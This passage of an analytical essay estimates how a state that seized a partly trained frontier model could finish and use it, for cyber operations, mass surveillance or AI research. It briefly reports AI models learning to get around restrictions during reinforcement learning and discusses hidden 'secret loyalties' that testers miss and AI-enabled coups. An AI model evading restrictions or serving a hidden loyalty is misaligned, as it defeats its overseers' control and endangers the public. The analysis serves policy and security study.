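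None of these programmes has published a run close to the hypothetical one. Epoch AI estimates that leading Chinese open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the seized run is around 200 times larger. Small state programmes have practised adapting existing models, so they would be better placed to stop early and post-train the checkpoint than to finish its pretraining.

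### Why the arithmetic understates the work

The schedules count only computation that goes into the finished model, which is a minority of what developers pay for. Denain and Wu estimated that share by comparing companies' spending on research computing with the training cost of the models they released a few months later. The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they went public.

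| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs | Total as a multiple of the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training compute came from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%, although Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound.

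Because companies mostly pay for chips by the hour, these shares of spending indicate how a developer divides its chips' time. If the state divided its 60 days of post-training the same way, only 6 to 14 days would go into the version it kept, and the rest would go into trials, failed runs and data. If 6 to 14 days were not enough, post-training would have to take longer than 60 days.

The state also couldn't run experiments while it finished pretraining, because the schedule assumes the main run uses every chip for 156 days. If the state kept a fifth of the chips for experiments, finishing pretraining would take 195 days.

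A state resuming someone else's run can skip many of these experiments in pretraining. But the partners may have done little post-training work by the time of the seizure, so that part of the schedule is the most likely to grow.

### What could shorten it

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others by reading their papers, hearing rumours, training on answers from their models, or studying how those models behave. Just knowing that a result is possible may also help. Such companies should then spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins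 of error are wide.

The host state would have more to copy from than either company, because it might also hold the partners' code, settings and logs. Published recipes would help it most with post-training, where the partners' files probably contain little. IFM has promised to release the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of K2 Horizon. These would give any laboratory a complete worked example of training a large mixture-of-experts model.

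AI agents can also take over some of the engineering. After a seizure, the state might lose access to American companies' services, but it could run open models on its own chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of expert human work. According to Tom's Hardware, it put closed models at 8 to 12 hours and estimated that open models reach the same level about four months later.

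Agents of this kind could write graders, convert code and trace faults in the data, work that takes up much of a post-training team's time. They would still fail on many day-long tasks, so the state would need engineers who could tell good work from bad. If agents halved the time for post-training, the leading laboratory would finish on day 53 instead of day 83. The small laboratory would finish on day 201 instead of day 246, a much smaller proportional gain, because most of its schedule is computation that faster work by engineers would not shorten.

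Agents would help a small laboratory more if they raised its utilisation, since going from 15% to 30% would save 156 days of pretraining. I don't treat that as likely, because nobody has published a case of agents doing this on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The same tools are available to everyone else, and the leading developers have better ones, so agents probably save the state's competitors as much time as they save the state.

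### How quickly the frontier moves away

The four remaining partners, continuing from their own copies, would finish pretraining in about 39 days. With 60 days of post-training, they could release the system on day 99, only eight days later than if they had kept all five sites. A leading laboratory that finished the run on the seized site alone would have its system ready on day 216, almost four months after them.

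If the leading laboratory stopped pretraining early, it could finish on day 83, before the partners' release. Its model would match the best in the world that day only if the missing pretraining set it back by less than about 16 days of frontier progress, which is unlikely.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a more useful standard for a state with modest aims. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the analysis gave three months and 7 points. The index is imprecise for single models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159, a range wider than the average gap.

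The newest figure is slightly lower. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) compared the release dates of open and closed models using another combined index, from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so figures taken on release day are too favourable to open models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

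Open-weight models lag further in some abilities. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI estimated four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

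Public tests may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it cautions that poor hosting may lower open models' scores on private tests, since testers often use outside companies to host the models.

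### When a free download catches up

These figures give a rough date on which the seized model stops being better than the best free one:

X = R + λ − g

- X is the day, counted from the seizure, when a free model matches the state's model.
- R is the day when the developers release the finished system.
- λ is the open-weight lag in days.
- g is how far the state's model falls short of the finished system, measured in days of frontier progress.

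The formula assumes that the finished system would be at the frontier on its release. In the example, R is 99, so with a lag of 120 days and a perfect copy of the finished system, X is 219, a little over seven months after the seizure. The state benefits only if its own model is ready before then. The leading laboratory that finishes the run on the seized site would be ahead of the free models for three days, while the small laboratory would finish 27 days too late.

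The result depends heavily on when the seizure happens, because the state has one site and the partners have four:

| Run complete at the seizure | Partners release | Free model catches up | Leading laboratory finishes | Small laboratory finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Day 125 | Day 245 | Day 320 | Day 350 |
| 60% | Day 99 | Day 219 | Day 216 | Day 246 |
| Nine tenths | Day 70 | Day 190 | Day 99 | Day 129 |

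If the state finishes a run that is nine tenths complete, it has two or three months with a model better than any available for download. Finishing a run that is a third complete is pointless on these assumptions, unless the state can add many more chips.

Stopping early does better at 60%, because the state gains time and loses some quality. The leading laboratory's model is ready on day 83, so it beats the free models for 136 days minus the shortfall g. The small laboratory's model is ready on day 113 and beats them for 106 days minus g. Nobody has measured g for a run stopped at this point. If the missing pretraining and weaker post-training together set the model back by more than about four and a half months of frontier progress, even the leading laboratory would have done as well with a free model. The small laboratory's limit is three and a half months, and its weaker post-training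 makes it more likely to exceed that.

The date when free models catch up with the finished system depends heavily on the assumed lag. With Raschka's 93 days, it is day 192. For cyber ability, where the lag is about 200 days, it is day 299, which would give even the small laboratory 53 days of advantage after finishing the run. A state that wants the model for cyber operations therefore has more reason to seize it than one that wants a general assistant.

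Epoch AI's data give little support for the idea that the seized run's size would protect its value for longer. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model released less than seven months later, in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth as much, and scored slightly higher.

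A free model also has advantages that the formula leaves out. It is available on the day of the seizure, it has already been through post-training, and the state can train it further on its own tasks. The seized site also has enough chips to run it. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more chips, which is out of reach for most people who download it but less than a thousandth of the chips at the seized site.

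The comparison would change if developers stopped publishing their best models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta has moved from open to closed models, while Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences on their largest ones. A state that has just seized a data centre is unlikely to care about licence terms, but each extra month before the parameters come out would add a month to the useful life of the seized model.

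## Whether the base model is itself the prize

A state might need most of a year to turn a mid-run checkpoint into a finished system. Some researchers would say that it already had most of the value when it seized the checkpoint, because the weights are the hardest thing to produce. Others think that stolen weights lose their value quickly and that the thief learns little from them. One can also argue that an untuned model does its holder more harm than good. Which view is right depends mostly on what the state wants the model for and how far the training run had got.

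### The weights as the scarce part

RAND (2024) set out the first argument in a report on protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The weights of an advanced model are the product of a great deal of computing, text and know-how. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights has to gather the same inputs, but someone who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the cost of the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

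The two costs differ greatly. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million pays for about 16 trillion output tokens, enough to run the 30,000 agents in the serving example for 120 days.

Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, made the point more bluntly in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A thief might still need details of the architecture and some understanding of machine learning, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He also said that the quoted training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, so a theft saves more than those figures. Once thieves run the model on their own machines, its developer can no longer monitor them, and the thieves can train away the model's refusals.

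Nevo still holds much of this view. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, which he co-wrote, agrees that anyone who holds a frontier model's weights can use its abilities at once, without doing any research. But it also argues that some of the know-how behind a model is in some respects worth more than any single model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human preferences. Someone who had learned this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

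*AI Security Priorities* is closer to the 2024 position. It calls the weights the end product of the developer's whole investment and warns that their theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

All three sources are about finished models. RAND's list of two missing things is accurate for a thief who copies a released assistant. A state with a mid-run checkpoint also needs the rest of pretraining, the post-training, and people who can do both.

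### A model that will serve whoever trains it

Some researchers would add a political reason to value the checkpoint. A finished commercial model has refusals and values that its developer chose, and the state would have to remove those that got in its way. A base model has few of them, so the state could train it from the start to obey a particular ruler or agency.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why this would appeal to an authoritarian government. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal. With AI, it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

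A coup would also become easier to organise. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use only internally, notes that traditional coups need many conspirators. It describes how one company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a next-generation system might gradually use it to consolidate power. Outsiders who copied the system could try the same. The research organisation Forethought considers this kind of exclusive access a main risk factor for AI-enabled coups. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the idea to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and distinguishes the danger of what the model can do from the question of who controls access to it.

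Loyalty is a weaker reason than capability to seize a checkpoint, though, because it is already easy to train into other models. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can train a hidden loyalty to a chosen person or state into open-weight models, and outside testers who see only the model's answers may fail to notice. A ruler who wants an obedient model can therefore start from a free download. The ruler may not be able to download a model that can replace enough officials, analysts or soldiers to matter, but a mid-run checkpoint cannot do that either until someone has trained it to work as an agent.

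The checkpoint may already be shaped toward certain behavior, since some developers put text about good conduct into pretraining. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that developers who blend post-training into pretraining might never need to produce a fully trained model that only predicts text. Partners in a shared run could do this deliberately, and a state that seized the checkpoint would then have to undo some of their training, as it would with a finished model.

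### A wasting asset

Some of the doubt about the value of stolen weights comes from Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which goes through a thief's possible motives. He says he wrote it hastily and polished it for about an hour, so the post is only as credible as its arguments.

Banerjee expects no profit from selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI, and a developer that had lost its weights could respond by releasing its best model. The host state faces smaller obstacles because it has also seized 100,000 chips and could block foreign competitors at home, but few customers abroad would have reason to choose its service. Banerjee thinks other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but then doubts it because free models may be only a couple of months behind.

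He also thinks a thief would learn the architecture from the weights "but not much else", unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. A reader of the post replied that such documents are probably not in the training data.

A host state is in a better position than Banerjee's thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe know-how as spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a training site has to hold at least the training code. Banerjee himself expects anyone able to steal the weights to have taken many of the developer's technical secrets as well. The state might therefore learn how the partners balanced the experts, mixed the data and stabilised the run. It could use these lessons in its next model, long after the checkpoint was obsolete.

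The training recipe is also of limited value to whoever seizes it. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to follow it, so a small laboratory would gain less from it than a leading one. The partners could also split their code between sites so that no site had all of it. If the host's own engineers had helped to design the run, the state would already know most of the recipe and gain little by seizing it.

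The checkpoint loses value as other people find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, falling to roughly a third after a year. In the hypothetical example, a checkpoint from a run that is 60% complete contains 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which the seized site would need about 234 days to repeat. If the trend continued and the state kept up with the new methods, the same site could produce an equal base model in about 78 days a year later, and in 26 days after two years. Ord, who also counts cheaper hardware, estimates that the value of not having to train a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year.

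Banerjee makes one large exception, for an unreleased model that speeds up the thief's own AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's researchers five times as fast. A lagging country that copied it could speed up its own research by as much and might overtake the leaders. He explicitly includes models still under development, so a mid-run checkpoint could qualify if it were good enough at research.

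### A danger to its holder

The argument that an untuned model endangers the state rests on several warnings. A raw base model doesn't reliably obey anyone. To make it useful as an agent, the state has to run reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models learned to get around restrictions during such training. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against using an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally. The state would use its model on its most sensitive networks, without help from the original developers.

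Training the model to be loyal might also go wrong. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, explains that a model can understand whom it should serve and still learn something broader than its trainer intended. Training a model to favour one government's views on a few subjects might produce one that favours authoritarian governments in general, or one that behaves badly in many other situations. A model that favours authoritarian governments in general would be a problem for a dictator whose rival is a foreign dictator, because it might favour the rival too.

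According to the post itself, this probably would not hold anyone back for long. It cites two experiments in which loyalties trained into models worked as intended, without affecting unrelated behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent emergent misalignment in most open models, which also suggests that bad generalisation is a risk to test for rather than a certainty.

The danger is also much smaller for a model that only writes text than for an agent, so the warnings are a strong reason not to rush an agent into service but give little reason to leave the checkpoint alone.

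### How much of the ability comes after pretraining

RAND's argument from scarcity was easier to accept in 2024, when pretraining accounted for more of what a model could do than it does now. Trinity Large, for example, gained far more on graduate-level science questions from post-training than from the last 41% of pretraining, while its general knowledge improved only slightly across both stages. A seized checkpoint would therefore contain most of the finished system's knowledge, but much less of its skill in using it.

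Whether the checkpoint contains the scarce part depends on the host. RAND's argument fits a leading laboratory best, because a large pretrained model might be the one input it is short of. However, the laboratory gains only the difference between that model and its own.

A small laboratory would gain much more from the same file if it could finish the model, but it lacks experienced staff, who are harder to seize than a building. It might detain some of the engineers at the site, but the people who knew the post-training methods could be in another country.

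### How soon a free model is as good

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make stolen weights worthless. Nevo accepted that this matters for economic competition between countries, but he thought a theft could still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worried more about misuse, because if someone can use a model to do something terrible, it doesn't help that the developer has a better one a few months later.

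This is a good answer for newer closed models, but not for free ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the seized copy adds nothing to what its holder could do anyway. RAND accepted this in 2024, when it left public models out of its study because protecting particular copies of them no longer has any point.

Free models are about four months behind the frontier, so it is hard to argue that the weights alone would give a state an advantage of years. That claim is easier to defend if the state also learns the partners' methods, or if developers stop publishing strong models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier ability reaches even models that run on consumer hardware in less than a year.

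For the seized model, the previous estimates left one quantity open. Free models catch up sooner with a model that missed part of its pretraining, and how much sooner depends on the size of that handicap, g, measured in days of frontier progress. A rough value follows from the growth rates in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Training computing for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have added a factor of about three, so the frontier's effective computing grows about fifteenfold a year. The handicap is the time the frontier takes to grow by the missing factor:

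g = 365 × ln(1/k) / ln(15)

- g is the handicap in days.
- k is the share of the planned computation that the state's model has received, including the anneal.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

In the example, the run was 60% complete and the anneal adds a tenth of that, so k is 0.66 and g is about 56 days. Free models would match the finished system on day 219 and this weaker model on about day 163. A leading laboratory that stopped early would have its model ready on day 83 and stay ahead of free models for about 80 days. A small laboratory would have its model ready on day 113 and stay ahead for about 50 days.

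These figures favour the state, because they include no handicap for weaker post-training. They also treat a shorter run as an ordinary smaller one, though the best data often come last and the state may not have them. If the frontier's effective computing grew only fivefold a year, the missing pretraining would set the state back 94 days. The advantage would then shrink to about 42 days for the leading laboratory and 12 for the small one.

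### Cyber operations

Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, so this is the easiest use to foresee. Much of the value lies in agents that can carry out a long attack by themselves, and the state needs the finished system or something close to it to run them.

If its staff only want help reading unfamiliar code or foreign documents, a text-only model would be enough. Free models already do that, so a seizure would add little.

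For cyber work, the seizure's main benefit is the freedom that Nevo described. A state that uses a company's service can expect the company to refuse requests, record them and suddenly cut off its access. Free models also give the state this freedom, but their cyber ability lags by about 200 days, so they would match the state's weaker model on about day 243. A leading laboratory would be ahead of the free models for about 160 days and a small one for 130.

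The longer period matters because it leaves time for careful training. A leading laboratory could add two or three months of work on keeping its agents within their orders and still have more than two months of advantage left. For a general-purpose assistant, where the advantage is 80 days, the same work would use up most or all of it. A small laboratory that needed six months of post-training before it trusted its agents would be ready on day 203, with about 40 days left.

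Those months are valuable only if the state has operations planned for them. Defenders also get better tools in that time, including the partners' finished system, which would come out on day 99.

### Domestic surveillance

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, continued progress could let authoritarian governments process vast amounts of data to identify dissenters. The same ability could help stop terrorists or people plotting a coup. Both uses mostly require the model to read and sort a huge number of short texts. This work needs the finished system least, because an annealed base model could do it with a few solved examples in its prompt, and light fine-tuning would make it more consistent.

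It also needs the seized model least. Suppose a country has 50 million people who each write 50 messages a day, at 40 tokens a message. That is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. DeepSeek's published figures for its older V3 and R1 models work out at about 4,000 new tokens a second on each H800 chip, so about 290 chips running such a model could keep up. With a model 30 times slower, the state would need about 8,700. Using a large frontier model would mainly increase the number of chips needed for a task that free models can already do.

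A better model might still make fewer mistakes, and in a large population small error rates matter. Suppose the regime is looking for 50,000 people among the 50 million. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 45,000 correct names and about 500,000 wrong ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would produce about 50,000 wrong names, so almost half the list would be correct.

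Whether this is worth a seizure depends on how much the regime minds accusing the wrong people. If it has enough police to investigate half a million citizens, or is willing to punish them without investigation, the cheaper model is good enough. The data the state holds on each person probably accounts for more of the difference between the two error rates than the model does. A finished agent could follow up the flagged cases on its own, which would be a much larger change than better sorting, but it would need the same post-training as any other agent.

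### Faster AI research

Banerjee's exception makes research potentially the most valuable use. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress accelerates dramatically by 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats automated research as the first dangerous threshold for hidden loyalties, because a model that trains its successors can pass its traits on to them. A state that held such a model before its rivals would have a strategic advantage, even if the model became outdated within months.

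A raw checkpoint would not give the state a system that can do AI research. That research involves long tasks such as planning an experiment, changing a large program, running it and interpreting an unexpected result. A mid-run model may have a context of only a few thousand words and has not been trained to use tools. It could write extra training text, sort data by quality or complete short pieces of code, but free models can do these things too. The checkpoint may be most useful to researchers as something to study, because a laboratory could use it to test post-training methods on a far larger model than any it had trained.

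After post-training, the benefit depends on how much faster the laboratory works with the seized model than with the best model it could use otherwise. If it works m times as fast for W days, before a free model gives everyone the same help, its extra progress is:

extra progress = (m − 1) × W

With an advantage of 80 days, a leading laboratory would gain 320 days of progress at Banerjee's factor of five, and eight days at a factor of 1.1. But the laboratory would have spent the site's first 83 days annealing and post-training the model, when it could have used the chips for its own experiments. If the site were its only source of computing, and its progress depended on computing alone, the seized model would have to about double the laboratory's speed during the 80 days to make up for the 83 days spent preparing it.

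A checkpoint like the one in the example is unlikely to do that. Its training compute, 6 × 10^26 FLOP, is only slightly more than the speculative estimate for Grok 4, a model from mid-2025. Better methods since then would make the new model stronger, but its size gives no reason to expect a research assistant far better than those leading laboratories already have, so m would probably be close to one for them.

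A small laboratory, by contrast, might have a large m because its own models are weak, but it would have little research to speed up and few people able to judge the results. The exception would apply best to a laboratory that is clearly behind the leaders but still large enough to run serious experiments, and only if the partners' run was much more ambitious than any other. The state would then need the finished system, or would have to do equally good post-training itself.

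### When in a run a seizure pays most

A later seizure gives the state a better model but leaves less time before the partners can release theirs to the rest of the world. The table combines the two effects, using the assumptions of the earlier schedules. Where the run is incomplete, the state stops pretraining and anneals. The last two columns give the number of days between the state's model being ready and a free model matching it.

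| Moment of the seizure | Handicap from missing pretraining | Free model matches the state's | Advantage, leading laboratory | Advantage, small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of pretraining | 135 days | Day 110 | 37 days | 7 days |
| 60% of pretraining | 56 days | Day 163 | 80 days | 50 days |
| 90% of pretraining | 1 day | Day 189 | 94 days | 64 days |
| Pretraining complete | None | Day 180 | 120 days | 90 days |
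| Post-training complete, not yet released | None | Day 120 | 120 days | 120 days |

The state gains most by waiting until the end. In this estimate, a leading laboratory gains nothing from the partners' post-training, because the estimate assumes that the laboratory does the same work in the same time. A small laboratory gains 30 days and, more importantly, gets post-training that it might never have managed alone. RAND's description fits at that point, since the state would hold an ability that it could use as soon as the serving software was running, which would take a few days or weeks.

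Waiting from 60% to 90% of pretraining, however, adds only 14 days, much less than the uncertainty in the estimates, so a state that feared losing its chance would have little reason to wait. If it seized the site at one third, a leading laboratory would have a model for about five weeks before a free one caught up. At the slower, fivefold rate of progress, a free model would already be better when the state finished.

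There are other reasons not to wait. Banerjee notes that a thief may get only one attempt, because developers tighten their security afterwards, and a government that sends soldiers into a data centre certainly gets only one. The weights may also leave its territory, because once pretraining ends, the partners no longer need every site and could do the post-training in a country they trust. The end of pretraining may therefore be a host state's last opportunity to seize the weights, and the partners know this too.

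On the other hand, a later checkpoint would have been trained on more of the partners' richest text, and would have learned more of whatever conduct they had chosen to teach through it. This matters to a ruler who wants a model without other people's values.

Developers keep updating a model after its first release, so there is no single point at which the system is complete. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes this point about hidden loyalties, and it applies to seizures too. A state that took the first finished version would miss the later improvements that the partners' users would get.

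These figures all compare the seized model with free ones, but a host that kept to the agreement would presumably get some lawful use of the finished system, perhaps under conditions that ruled out surveillance or attacks on other countries. For ordinary work by its own staff, that access would cost less than a seizure and come with updates. Seizing a finished model would then mostly gain the host freedom from those conditions, which is worth most to a state planning cyber operations.
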